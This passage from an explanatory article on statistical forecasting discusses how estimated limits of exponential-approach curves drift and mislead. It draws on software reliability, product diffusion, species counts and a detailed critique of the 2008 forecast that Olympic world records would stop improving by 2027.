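| 40 | 47 | 69 |

After 14 failures, the best estimate was that two faults remained, but at least 26 actually remained. The upper bound of 60 was much more useful. Many of the stages that Spreij left out of the table had infinite upper bounds.

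Some of these failures come from the data and others from misuse of the model. In *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981), Littlewood and Verrall found that a major reason for nonsensical results was people applying the model to programs whose reliability was getting worse. Their condition for finite estimates can be checked before fitting.

Jeske and Pham, in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001), showed that the estimates do not converge to the true parameters even if testing goes on forever. This is because b is the expected total number of faults, and each program supplies only one actual total. If b is 100, a typical program will have between 90 and 110 faults, so even finding all of them determines b only to within about 10. This hardly matters to a tester, who is concerned with the actual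 faults.

### Estimates that follow the latest data

If curvature is hard to measure, estimates of the limit should shift as a series lengthens. Market forecasters have seen this for decades with the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads through a population. The model has a ceiling m, the eventual number of adopters, a coefficient p for people who adopt independently, and a coefficient q for people who imitate earlier adopters. When q is zero, the model is the exponential approach.

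Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that published estimates of the ceiling often lie close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient fell by about 10%, and the coefficient for independent adoption rose by about 15%.

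A fitted ceiling may rise because the market itself is growing. To separate this explanation from estimation bias, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from a Bass curve with a fixed ceiling and found that the estimates shifted about as much as they did with real data. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, had fewer points or stopped further below the true ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien traced it to data that contained too little information for the number of parameters. In six innovations, adding parameters to the model increased the drift in the estimates.

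This is strong evidence that a fitted ceiling can rise with the data even when the true ceiling is fixed. The bias may not have the same direction for every curve. In the three-point example, an error that moves the limit away from the data moves it further than an equal and opposite error moves it closer, which would bias the average estimate away from the data. Bemmaor and Lee found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that the Bass estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on how skewed the diffusion curve is. A forecaster should expect the estimated limit to move, as the marathon limit later did, without assuming which way.

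Species counts allow a tougher test, because biologists have nearly finished some inventories and so nearly know the total. In the usual model, the number of species found each year is again proportional to the number still undiscovered. Plotting yearly finds against the number of species already known should therefore give a falling straight line that reaches zero at the total. Biologists often describe species in batches, such as in monographs, so the intervals below allow for more scatter than independent discoveries would produce. They are profile intervals, which can have no upper end.

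| Group | Years fitted | Estimated total | 95% interval | Known by 2000–2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 1876–2004 | 10,023 | 9,994–10,061 | 9,968 |
| Birds | 1838–1882 | 11,985 | 10,169–17,175 | 9,968 |
| British flowering plants | 1765–2006 | 1,469 | 1,459–1,488 | 1,458 |
| British flowering plants | 1754–1827 | 1,651 | 1,419–no upper end | 1,458 |
| Ferns and horsetails | 1990–2000 | 14,933 | 14,890–15,162 | 14,891 |
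| Ferns and horsetails | 1849–2000 | 134,795 | 31,629–no upper end | 14,891 |
| Mosses | 1902–1971 | 10,937 | 10,468–11,790 | 12,503 |
| Ants | 1910–1950 | 9,175 | 8,585–10,460 | 11,827 |

The method is most precise when discovery is nearly complete and an estimate is least needed. For birds and British plants, fits that include the latest discoveries give narrow intervals just above the known count. Without the last tenth of the British plant discoveries, the interval has no upper bound. For ferns and horsetails, the choice of starting year changes the estimate ninefold. New World grasses aren't in the table because their rate of discovery showed no decline, so no limit could be estimated.

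The estimates for mosses and ants are more worrying because their confidence intervals were narrow and wrong. In both groups, discovery slowed when biologists had found about 80% of the species known today, then picked up again, and the totals have since passed the upper ends of their intervals. A confidence interval covers scatter around the assumed curve but not a later change in how hard people search.

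The good results also depend partly on hindsight. The fits leave out early periods when discoveries were accelerating, and the preferred window for each group was the one with the narrowest interval among the windows that run to the present. Choosing windows this way makes the method look more precise than it would have to someone forecasting at the time.

### Limits from outside the data

One remedy is to set the limit from outside knowledge instead of estimating it. If the series is a percentage and everyone will eventually be included, the limit is 100%. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that a known ceiling removes a parameter from the fit. Because b and k are so strongly correlated, fixing b cuts the standard error of k by a factor of about 7.5 at kT = 1 and about 2.4 at kT = 3.

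Fixing b at a known value works only if that value is the actual limit. A bound is often easier to find but much less useful. Zero seconds is a bound for the mile record, but fixing b there would give a bad forecast. Similarly, a product may stop at 70% of households even though the scale goes to 100%. Fixing b at a wrong value is worse than estimating it from the data, because the estimate of k shifts to compensate and has a small standard error even though it is wrong.

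When outside evidence is informative but not exact, a Bayesian prior can express it as a probability distribution over possible limits. Suppose the three-point series gives an estimate of 75 with a standard error of 10, and physiology or the history of similar series suggests a limit of 80 with a standard deviation of 5. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 79.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5. Four-fifths of the weight comes from the prior, so the result mainly reflects the outside evidence. Even this calculation overstates how much the data contribute, because it uses the symmetric standard error. The data alone can't exclude any limit far below the series, so only the prior rules those limits out.

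Even a prior meant to be neutral affects the estimate. In the same example, a straight line has about 26% of the likelihood of the best exponential, and curves with very distant limits fit about as well as the line. If the forecaster spreads the prior evenly over all limits down to minus infinity, the distant limits outweigh those near the data because their range is infinite. The forecaster therefore has to cut the range off somewhere, and the estimate depends on where. A sensible report gives the estimate under at least two priors and states what those priors are.

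Some priors make a fitted curve level off even when the data are still rising. For this reason, Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, rejected the common prior that pushes the slope to zero at the end of the window. They studied laboratory measurements that rise to a plateau as an input increases. Their method always takes a measurement at the largest input and treats the fitted height there as the plateau. A chemist can choose a generous range of inputs for this purpose, but a forecaster can't take measurements at future dates.

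The method has an obvious weakness if the range is too short, and Navabi and Takoudis added a check for it, the window-sufficiency statistic. It divides the curve's rise over the second half of the input range by its height at the end of the range:

r = [f(x_max) − f(x_max/2)] / f(x_max)

For an exponential approach that starts from zero, this simplifies to r = 1 / (1 + exp(kT/2)). A straight line gives r = 0.5. The value falls to 0.38 at kT = 1, 0.18 at kT = 3, and 0.08 at kT = 5. A cutoff of r = 0.15 corresponds to kT = 3.5, when the series has covered 97% of the distance to its limit.

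Navabi and Takoudis tested the statistic on five kinds of simulated curve, with 20 noisy measurements of each. All the curves reached 95% of their plateau at an input of 2 seconds. The average r was 0.057 with a 5-second window and 0.335 with a half-second window. With the shorter window, the method recommended an input that achieved only 59% of the true plateau, with an interval about a twentieth of the normal width, and r was the only warning of the error. A cutoff of 0.15 flagged 84% of these truncated cases, and a cutoff of 0.10 flagged 99%. At the 0.15 cutoff, false alarms rose from 2% with a 5-second window to 32% with a 2.5-second window, which was still long enough.

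The same calculation works on a record if the forecaster measures improvement from the first value in the window. The mile record fell by 27.7 seconds between 1926 and 2026, and 6.7 of those came in the second half-century, so r is 0.24. The six-point series has a fitted r of 0.21. Both are above the 0.15 cutoff, yet the six-point series fixes its limit to within about two units, so the check is too strict when the forecaster has good grounds for using an exponential. For an exponential, r is just kT in another form and adds no information beyond the standard error. The check is more useful when the choice of curve is in doubt, because it requires no formula for the approach to the limit. An r as high as the mile's means that the record is still falling appreciably at the end of the window, and that the estimated limit depends on how the forecaster assumes the rest of the slowdown will go.

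## Measuring how close the series is

A forecaster who has estimated a limit usually wants to say how close the series has come to it. The level ratio gives the current value as a percentage of the limit, inverted when lower values are better so that it stays below 100%. The share of the gap closed is the improvement since the start divided by the total improvement the curve allows. With y₀ for the starting value and y for the current one, the formulas are

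level ratio = b / y for a falling series, or y / b for a rising one

share of the gap closed = (y₀ − y) / (y₀ − b)

The second formula works for both rising and falling series, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. A third measure is the time until the series comes within a chosen tolerance of the limit.

The first two measures can differ widely for the same series. At the third value of the error-free series, 84, the level ratio is 75/84 = 89%, but the series has closed only 16/25 = 64% of its gap.

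| Step | Value | Level ratio | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 90 | 83% | 40% |
| 2 | 84 | 89% | 64% |
| 3 | 80.4 | 93% | 78% |
| 4 | 78.24 | 96% | 87% |
| 5 | 76.94 | 97% | 92% |

The level ratio was already 75% before any improvement, so most of the 89% reflects where zero lies on the scale. This is clearer with temperature. A cup of coffee that has cooled from 90°C to 55°C in a 20°C room has closed half the gap to room temperature, but its level ratio is 20/55 = 36% in degrees Celsius and 293/328 = 89% in kelvins.

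Race times have a natural zero, but no runner will ever get near it. With the rough three-point limit of 3:39.5, the mile record's level ratio was 88% in 1926 and is 98.6% now. The record has closed 90% of the gap to that limit since 1926. The 99% that Berthelot and colleagues gave for Olympic records is also a level ratio. Geoffroy Berthelot's thesis, *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* (2014), gives the formulas behind that figure and measures progress as the difference between the final and initial level ratios, "expressed as a percentage of the asymptotic value". That description is exact only for rising series. When the series falls from 100 to 84, the level ratio gains 14 points, but the improvement of 16 is 21% of the limit.

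### Using the share of the gap closed

For decades, education researchers have used the share of the gap closed. According to Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, Frank Gery proposed it in 1972 as a "gap-closing measure" for comparing test scores before and after a course. Hake (1998) used it to compare 62 physics courses, which had 6,542 students in total. Those researchers knew the maximum score, but a forecaster has to estimate the limit, and any error in that estimate carries over into the share.

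The share also depends on the starting date. The mile record has closed 90% of its gap since 1926 but only 68% of the gap that remained in 1976. Shares from successive periods also can't be added together. A series that closes 40% of its gap and then 40% of what is left has closed 64% of the original gap.

With several series, a forecaster can either apply the formula to their averages or apply it to each series and average the results. For one class of 105 physics students, Bao got 0.44 from the class's average scores and 0.36 from averaging the students' individual results. Sports events are measured in seconds, metres and kilograms, so a forecaster can only average the individual ratios, which gives an event with almost no room to improve as much weight as one with a lot.

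The level ratio and the share can give different answers about which of two series improved more. Suppose vaccination coverage, which has a limit of 100%, rises from 40% to 60% in one region and from 90% to 96% in another. The first region gained more in level, 20 points against 6, but the second closed 60% of its gap and the first only 33%. Permanyer's *Measuring achievement and shortfall improvements in a consistent way* found that such conflicts are common in census data from five African countries. The argument for counting progress near the limit more heavily is that it is harder to make. Permanyer cites Amartya Sen's point that raising life expectancy from 75 to 80 is not the same as raising it from 40 to 45.

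Nanak Kakwani's index, one of those Permanyer discusses, suits the exponential approach particularly well. It measures progress by the fall in the logarithm of the gap, divided by a constant. Along an exponential, that logarithm falls by k in every unit of time, so progress over successive periods can be added together. Permanyer leaves this version out because the logarithm is undefined when an indicator reaches its bound. A fitted curve never reaches its limit, but the logarithm is still very sensitive to errors in b once the gap is small.

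### Times and speeds

Suppose the values 100, 90 and 84 are times in seconds for a 630-metre race. The average speeds are then 6.3, 7.0 and 7.5 metres per second, and a limit of 75 seconds corresponds to 8.4 metres per second. The level ratio is 89% whether it is calculated from times (75/84) or speeds (7.5/8.4), which is the advantage of inverting it for timed events. The share of the gap closed drops from 64% in time to 1.2/2.1 = 57% in speed. In general, the share in speed equals the share in time multiplied by the level ratio, so the two shares nearly agree when the series is close to its limit.

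That calculation converts a limit already estimated from times. Fitting the exponential directly to the speeds gives a different limit. The speeds improve by 0.7 and then 0.5 metres per second, so the three-point formula gives a limit of 8.75 metres per second, equivalent to a time of 72 seconds instead of 75. The level ratio is then 86%, the share of the gap closed is 49%, and the half-life rises from 1.36 steps to 2.06.

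Neither scale is the correct one. A gap that shrinks by a constant fraction in seconds doesn't do so in metres per second, so the two scales give slightly different curves, and both fit three points perfectly. The choice matters less when the series has changed little overall. The mile record has fallen by only 11% since 1926, and fitting speeds instead of times moves its three-point limit from 3:39.5 to 3:39.0 and the share closed from 90% to 87%. Fitting both scales and reporting both limits takes little work.

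### The arrival date

To calculate an arrival date, let ε be the tolerance as a fraction of the limit. A falling series arrives when its gap has shrunk to εb:

c·exp(−kt) = εb

Dividing by c and taking logarithms gives

t = (1/k)·ln(c / (εb))

Here t is counted from the start of the series, and c is replaced by its absolute value if the series is rising. With a tolerance of 1%, the series with c = 25 and b = 75 arrives at step 6.9, which is 4.9 steps after the value of 84. With the 0.05% tolerance that Berthelot and colleagues used, it arrives at step 12.7. Halving the tolerance delays arrival by one half-life, so the date depends heavily on the tolerance the forecaster picks.

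The tolerance εb is a fraction of the limit, so the date also depends on where zero lies. Stating the tolerance as a fraction δ of the starting gap removes this dependence and gives t = (1/k)·ln(1/δ), which contains neither b nor c. A tolerance in ordinary units, such as a tenth of a second, is easier for a reader to judge.

If k is 10% too low, the estimated arrival time is 11% too long. An error in b alone matters less. In this example, moving the limit by one unit while keeping the starting value and k fixed shifts the 1% date by only about 0.1 steps. But errors in b and k are correlated, and although they largely cancel in short-term forecasts, they add up here. A floor that is too low usually comes with a rate that is too slow, and both delay the estimated arrival.

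The next table uses the six-point series with errors. The middle row is the best fit, and the other two rows show the fits for c and k when the limit is fixed at roughly each end of its 95% profile interval.

| Limit | k | Within 1% of its limit | Within 0.05% of its limit | Reaches 76 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73 | 0.43 | step 8.4 | step 15.4 | step 5.1 |
| 75.3 | 0.53 | step 6.6 | step 12.3 | step 6.7 |
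| 77 | 0.63 | step 5.4 | step 10.2 | never |

The last column shows when the series will reach a fixed mark of 76, and there the order reverses. Lowering the estimated limit delays the series' arrival near that limit but brings forward the date when it falls below 76. With a limit of 77, the curve never reaches 76.

Dates near a limit are also hard to estimate because the curve is nearly flat there. Navabi and Takoudis show that the error in the date is approximately the error in the curve's height, measured relative to the target level, divided by the curve's slope. On an exponential the slope is k times the gap, so the same error in height shifts the date twice as far when the gap is half as large. Their simulations estimated the input at which a curve reached a given share of its plateau. For shares between 25% and 75%, the average errors were about 0.02 seconds or less. For 95%, where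 the correct input was 2 seconds, the average error ranged from −0.4 to +1.1 seconds, depending on the type of curve.

### Simulated draws instead of plus or minus

The arrival time contains 1/k, so even a symmetric uncertainty in k produces a lopsided uncertainty in the date. Suppose k is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.15, and the logarithm in the formula is known to be 3.5. The estimated arrival time is 7.0 steps, and the usual approximation gives a standard error of 2.1 and a 95% interval from 2.9 to 11.1. Putting the ends of the 95% interval for k into the formula gives 4.4 to 17.0 instead. The symmetric interval understates how late the arrival could be and includes early dates that the data make very unlikely.

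When several parameters are uncertain, simulation is the easiest way to estimate the arrival date and its uncertainty correctly. The forecaster draws b, c and k from their joint distribution, which preserves the correlation between them, then calculates an arrival date from each draw and reports the median with, say, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Draws in which the series never reaches a fixed mark count as "never", and if they make up more than 2.5% of the total, the interval has no upper end. The mean date is not useful, because a few draws with k close to zero can dominate it.

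Berthelot and colleagues followed this approach, with 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution. Their method allows the uncertainty in the dates to be asymmetric, but it assumes that the uncertainty in the parameters is symmetric. When a series has slowed only a little, some draws will have a negative k or a limit that the series has already passed. Draws from a Bayesian posterior that excludes those values are safer, but they depend on the prior, as the estimate of the limit does.

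Navabi and Takoudis choose which percentile to report as a single date based on how bad it is to be wrong in each direction, so the median isn't always the best choice. If each step of predicting too early is three times as bad as each step of predicting too late, the forecaster should report the 75th percentile.

### The limit of the trend and a limit at given odds

All of these measures take the limit to be b, the value where the average trend levels off. Individual performances scatter around the trend, so some will be better than b even if the estimate is perfect.

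Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University, explained the difference between confidence and prediction intervals in The Conversation using the cricketer Don Bradman, who averaged 99.94 runs in Test matches. The 95% confidence interval for that average is 71.0 to 128.8, and the prediction interval for a single further innings is 0 to 343.5. (The narrower range is for Bradman's long-run average, though Angus applies it to the average of ten more innings. By the same arithmetic, the range for a ten-innings average is about 18 to 182.) *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) similarly distinguishes the expected time of the next world record from the range in which that one swim's time could fall.

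A limit at given odds is one end of a prediction interval, calculated for the distant future, when the curve is flat. For the six-point series, the trend limit is 75.3 with a standard error of 0.60, and the scatter around the curve has a standard deviation of 0.40. Combining the standard error and standard deviation gives √(0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.72. The forecaster multiplies this by a factor from Student's t distribution and subtracts the result from 75.3.

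| Odds of a value beyond the limit | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 75.3 |
| 1 in 4 | 74.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 74.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 72.0 |

More data would shrink the standard error of b but not the scatter. Even if b and the scatter were known exactly, the 1-in-10 limit would be about half a unit below the trend limit. The table could also be extended indefinitely, because under this model longer odds always give a lower limit. A statement about how close a series is to its limit therefore needs to include the odds.

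*A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (Angus, 2019) sets the marathon limit at 1:58:05, a time with a 1-in-10 chance of ever being run under its model. According to Outside's *How Likely Is a Sub-Two Hour Marathon in 2020?*, the model put the chance of a sub-two-hour marathon ever happening at about 1 in 2, so the trend itself levelled off at about two hours.

The meaning of the odds is less clear. *Outside* describes the 1-in-10 limit as a time with only a 10% chance of ever being broken. In Monash University's *Breaking through the sub-two-hour marathon barrier*, Angus applies the odds to a single race held on a given date. These readings differ greatly, because if each race independently had a 1-in-10 chance of beating some time, a runner would more likely than not beat it within seven races. The single-race reading is also doubtful because Angus fitted the model to world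 records. The scatter measures how far records fall from their own trend, which is little help in estimating the odds for an ordinary race.

An outcome with a low estimated probability can also happen soon. *Six-Minute Man Sander Eitrem 5:58.52* (2026) modelled the fastest 5,000-metre speed skating races up to the 2024–25 season and estimated the chance of a new world record at 10.9% and of a time under six minutes at 1.2%. The confidence intervals around both figures were strongly skewed. Eitrem then became the first man to skate the distance in under six minutes.

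## The 2008 forecast for Olympic world records

In 2008 Berthelot and colleagues at IRMES, a sports research institute in Paris, applied the exponential approach to every Olympic event with a measurable result. They collected 3,263 world records from 147 events in athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting, covering the years from 1896, when the modern Games began, to 2007. On average, an event's first record was at 75% of the estimated limit, and its record in 2007 was at 99%. The team forecast that half of all records would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027.

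In the 100 metres, that tolerance is half of a hundredth of a second, so a record that close to its limit could not improve while officials time the race in hundredths. In the pole vault it is 3 millimetres, and records rise by whole centimetres, so such a record could not improve there either. In the marathon it is about 4 seconds, so the record could still improve slightly. For many events, the forecast therefore meant that athletes would have set their last record by 2027.

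The dates cover only 125 of the events. The team left out 20 weightlifting events that officials had abolished or whose weight categories had changed, and two in which the javelin had changed. The team estimated that 16 of the 125 were already within the tolerance in 2007 and that 90% would be by 2068. Inserm's *La fin du « Citius »* (2008), a press notice from the French medical research institute, gave the 2027 claim fairly accurately. CORDIS's *Sporting world records to end in 2060*, from the European Union's research news service, went further, reporting no new records at all after 2060.

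### Splitting each record into periods

A single exponential rarely fits a century of records, as the mile showed, so Berthelot and colleagues divided each event into periods and fitted a separate curve to each. To find the periods, they fitted a curve to the event's first three records, then added one record at a time, refitting the curve and noting the adjusted r² each time. They ended the period where adjusted r² peaked and began a new one. Every period had to contain at least three records and last at least six years.

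The 147 events produced 363 periods, or about 2.5 each. The average period had nine records and lasted 26 years. Each event's forecast depends only on its last period, and the team acknowledged that an event whose last period began recently might improve further than the fit suggested.

This procedure almost guarantees good fits. Adjusted r² peaks just before a record that departs from the curve, so the procedure starts a new period at that record and fits a new curve from there. Even if progress came in several bursts, each with a different cause, the procedure would produce a series of well-fitting exponentials. The high average r² is therefore poor evidence that any of the curves will continue.

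The number of periods is more informative. Since 147 events had 363 periods, progress restarted 216 times, and in most of those cases the record probably later passed the limit that the earlier period would have suggested. The periods add up to about 9,400 years of competition, or one restart per event every 43 years. If restarts had continued at that rate after 2007, roughly a third of events would have had at least one by 2027, but the forecast allows for none. Berthelot and colleagues made the forecast conditional on "present conditions prevailing", but their own division of the past into periods suggests that conditions often change within twenty years.

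### A limit tied to the last record

The published equation also differs from the usual exponential approach. For each period it is

y(t′) = Δ·exp(−a·t′) + b

where t′ runs from 0 at the period's first record to 1 at its last, a is the rate constant on that scale and b is the limit. In an ordinary fit, the number in front of the exponential is the starting gap, c, and the forecaster estimates it. Here it is Δ, which Berthelot and colleagues defined as the first record minus the last. That is the improvement already observed. The starting gap should be larger, because it also includes any improvement still to come.

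Fixing Δ in this way pulls the limit, b, towards the last record. At t′ = 0 the curve equals b + Δ, which matches the first record only if b equals the last one. At t′ = 1 it equals b + Δ·exp(−a), which matches the last record only if b lies Δ·exp(−a) beyond that record. With the team's average a of 3.0, that distance is 5% of the period's improvement. A least-squares fit balances the errors at the two ends, which leaves little room for the limit to fall outside this narrow range.

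The next table shows the equation applied to three invented series. The first is a straight line. The second is the first three values of the error-free series from earlier sections, which has a true limit of 75, and the third is all six values of that series.

| Series | Last value | True limit | Fitted limit | Fitted level ratio | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 90, 80 | 80 | none | 79.5 | 99% | 0.93 |
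| 100, 90, 84 | 84 | 75 | 83.6 | 99% | 0.98 |
| All six values | 76.94 | 75 | 76.4 | 99% | 0.996 |

All three series come out at 99% of their limits, including the one that isn't slowing down. The second series is actually at 89% of its limit and the third at 97%. An ordinary fit with a free starting gap would recover the limit of 75 exactly for both.

The team probably fitted the equation as printed. In a companion study, *From Oxford to Hawaii Ecophysiological Barriers Limit Human Progression*, Desgorces, Berthelot and colleagues (2008) wrote the same formula with the same definition of Δ. Both papers describe only a and b as estimated, and the simulations in the first paper drew two coefficients for each event. The splitting procedure is further evidence, because a curve with three free parameters fits three records perfectly and leaves adjusted r² undefined. If the amplitude was fixed,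 the 99% figure depends heavily on the equation and can't be used to measure how much athletes could still improve.

The men's 100 metres shows how much a different fit can change the estimated limit. According to Afrik-News (2008), the team put the limit at 9.67 seconds, 0.07 below the record of 9.74 at the time. That August, after Usain Bolt ran 9.69, a blogger fitted an exponential with a free starting gap to the records since 1912. *World records for men's 100 m defy* (ideaisaac, 2008) gives the resulting limit as 9.43 seconds, 0.26 below Bolt's record, with a probable error of 0.17, meaning roughly even odds that the limit lies between 9.26 and 9.60. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the blogger used a single period and had Bolt's new record.

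### More uncertainty than room for improvement

Berthelot and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each limit from 10,000 simulated draws. On average, the interval extended 2.28% on either side of the limit. A typical record was only 1% short of its limit, so the interval reached well past the record to limits that athletes had already beaten. For the 100 metres, where the estimated limit was 9.67 seconds, an interval of average width would run from 9.45 to 9.89 seconds, although the record was already 9.74.

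The interval also extends more than 45 times as far on each side as the 0.05% tolerance for counting a record as having reached its limit. A forecaster who knows a limit only to within 2% can't tell whether a record is within 0.05% of it.

The arrival-date formula from the previous section still gives a date, with Δ in place of the starting gap:

t′ = (1/a)·ln(Δ / (0.0005·b))

For a period of average length and average a, in which the record improved by 10% of the limit, t′ is 1.77, which is about 46 years after the period began and 20 years after its last record. If the improvement was 5%, arrival comes 14 years after the last record. The formula therefore tends to give dates a couple of decades ahead for a typical event. The wait after the last record is proportional to the length of the last period, which the r² rule chose.

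The published interval for the 2027 date runs from 2002 to 2120. One problem is that it starts five years before the data end. Another is that the team calculated it by averaging the ends of the 125 events' separate intervals, which describes the uncertainty for a typical single event. If the events' errors were independent, the date by which half of all events arrive would be much more certain than that, since early and late arrivals would offset each other. But the fixed amplitude shifts every event in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shared error.

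### The case for a general slowdown

The argument for approaching limits rests only partly on the fitted values. Berthelot and colleagues found the same pattern in events lasting seconds and events lasting hours, in men's and women's events, in relays and individual races, and in sports that use mainly the legs or the whole body. They took this as support for a universal model. The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the splitting procedure would find exponentials in most series that improve unevenly. But a slowdown also appears in two simpler measures that don't involve fitting a curve.

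The number of new records per event per year fell from 0.72 to 0.17 in the decline that began in 1971. The average improvement on the previous record also fell, from 2.4% in the first thirty years of the data to 1.0% in the last ten.

The number of new records fell while the number of athletes grew. Some 240 competitors from 14 nations took part in the 1896 Games, compared with 11,100 from 202 nations in 2004. Training, nutrition and medicine were also improving, and the Cold War gave both sides a reason to spend money on sport. The team argued that if records became rarer under these conditions, athletes must be running out of room to improve. The two world wars had delayed progress by an estimated 6.4 and 13.4 years, but no comparable conflict could explain the decline after 1971.

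This is the team's best argument, although the increase in competitors overstates the increase in possible record holders. The team reports that a small group of rich countries supplied 95% of the records, so most of the nations that joined the Games added few contenders. Even without a limit on performance, new records become rarer in a growing population of athletes, though more slowly.

The team noted that athletes suspected or later convicted of doping held some of the final records, and concluded that the true limits might be even closer than estimated. But doping could also explain the slowdown. If testing became stricter after doped athletes had set very fast times, records would stall even while clean athletes continued to improve.

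### What happened to the records

The predicted limit for the 100 metres stood for about eighteen months. Science News' *World record speeds for two Olympics events have fallen over time* (2024) recounts that Bolt ran 9.58 seconds in Berlin in August 2009. He beat the limit by 0.09 seconds, an error of less than 1% and well inside the average interval of 2.28%, but larger than the entire improvement the team had thought possible.

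The table covers six events. It uses the team's own limit for the 100 metres. For the other five, it uses a benchmark that assumes the 2007 record was at 99% of its limit, the study's average. The 2026 records come from two announcements by World Athletics, the sport's governing body: *Ratified* (2026) in July and *Ratified* in September.

| Event | Record at end of 2007 | Limit or benchmark | Later record | Improvement |
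| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men's 100 m | 9.74 s | 9.67 s | 9.58 s (2009) | 1.6% |
| Men's 110 m hurdles | 12.88 s | 12.75 s | 12.75 s (2026) | 1.0% |
| Men's pole vault | 6.14 m | 6.20 m | 6.31 m (2026) | 2.8% |
| Men's marathon | 2:04:26 | 2:03:11 | 1:59:30 (2026) | 4.0% |
| Women's 100 m | 10.49 s | 10.39 s | none | 0% |
| Men's long jump | 8.95 m | 9.04 m | none | 0% |

Three of the six records have clearly passed the limit or benchmark, one has just reached it, and two haven't changed. The forecast did particularly badly on the pole vault, where the record had stood since 1994 and so looked final in 2007. Mondo Duplantis has since cleared 6.31 metres. For that height to be within the event's limit, the 2007 record could have been at most 97.3% of the limit, which is about two standard deviations below the study's average. Records can also stand for many years before they improve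 again. Aries Merritt's 2012 hurdles record lasted until Ja'Kobe Tharp broke it in June 2026.

Six well-known events are not a random sample of 125, so these results don't show that half of the limits have failed. A later paper by the same team, *Athlete atypicity on the edge of human achievement* (Berthelot, Tafflet and colleagues, 2010), followed 41,351 top performances in 70 athletics and swimming events and used a different curve, the Gompertz. It reported that 64% of athletics events had not improved since 1993, which supports the view that progress had slowed sharply.

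A stalled record isn't necessarily close to its limit, however. Florence Griffith Joyner set the women's 100 metres record in 1988, and it still stood in February 2025. *The ultimate 100 meter records* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) gives an estimate of 10.34 seconds for the best possible time, from the same extreme-value study that put the men's at 9.56. That leaves room for a 1.4% improvement, nearly thirty times the 2008 tolerance. Berthelot and colleagues fitted the event once with Griffith Joyner's record and once without it, evidently because they had doubts about it.

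The men's long jump is the other long-standing case. An AFP report in the Jamaica Observer (2012), which repeated the forecast for 2027, gave the long jump, unbroken since 1991, and the pole vault as its two examples of records that had stopped improving. Duplantis has since broken the pole vault record many times. A forecaster in 2012 could not have told from the two series which record would start improving again.

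The forecast's deadline is only weeks away, but its passing won't establish whether the forecast was right. A record that passes a fitted limit proves that limit wrong, but a record that stops improving could be either 0.05% or 3% from its limit. Even a complete halt in half of the events would therefore not confirm the claim.

### The swimsuits of 2008 and 2009

The forecast assumed "present conditions prevailing," but conditions in swimming changed almost immediately. Manufacturers had introduced high-technology suits around 1999, and in 2008 they released polyurethane models that compressed the body and reduced drag. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Records la technologie passe devant la physiologie*, swimmers wearing the suits set 25 world records at the Beijing Olympics and won 94% of the medals. The blogger Keith Lyons quotes an AFP report of 47 records in 2009.

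Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues (2015), in *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?*, estimated that three generations of suits had improved elite swimmers' performances by 3% on average. This was three times the margin that the 2008 study had left for a typical record, so the suits alone were enough to carry a record past its estimated limit.

Swimming's governing body banned the suits from January 2010. By the end of that year, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, performances had fallen by about 1.8% for men and 1.4% for women. This quick reversal is good evidence that the suits had caused much of the gain. Berthelot told Scientific American that the progress of 2008 and 2009 was a "technological artifact", and the magazine concluded from the team's work that swimming fans should get used to the existing records.

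Swimmers later made up for the loss of the suits. The Washington Post reports that many of the records from those years have since been broken, and that the winning time in three-quarters of swimming events was faster at the Tokyo Games in 2021 than in Beijing. Winning times are not records, and pools and fields differ between Games. But nearly all the Beijing medallists wore the suits, so the Tokyo winners had to offset the loss of that equipment before they could beat those times. If the ban slowed swimmers by around 1.5%, the Tokyo winners who were faster made up more than the 1% that the 2008 study estimated was left to gain in total.

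### Ten outdoor events

Later in 2008 the team extended the method to races in which equipment and weather matter more. Desgorces and colleagues studied the best performances in ten outdoor events, including the Oxford-Cambridge boat race, the English Channel swim, the Hawaii Ironman triathlon, the Vasaloppet ski race in Sweden, and transatlantic sailing. This gave them eleven series, because two organisations keep cycling's hour record under different rules and the team treated each version separately.

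On average, the current best was at 94.6% of its limit, and seven of the series were above 97%. The team expected the average event to come within 0.05% of its limit in 2049, give or take 32 years. Events that depend heavily on technology, such as sailing and speed skiing, were at 90.4%, compared with 98.0% for the rest.

The two cycling records for distance covered in an hour show that an estimated limit applies to a particular set of rules. Under the rules of the International Cyclist Union, which required a traditional bicycle, the estimated limit was 49.8 kilometres. For streamlined recumbent machines, it was 91.9 kilometres. Both records involve an hour of pedalling, so most of the difference comes from what the rules allow.

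The companion paper lists every limit with its interval, so it is easier to score than the Olympic forecast. Three of the series it placed closest to their limits have since passed those limits.

| Series | Fitted limit | Interval | Later performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour record, Cyclist Union rules | 49.8 km | 49.4–51.2 km | 51.1 km (by 2015) |
| Hawaii Ironman | 8:02:12 | 8:00–8:03 | 7:52:39 (2018) |
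| Vasaloppet | 3:36:38 | 3:30:50–3:42:37 | 3:28:18 (2021) |

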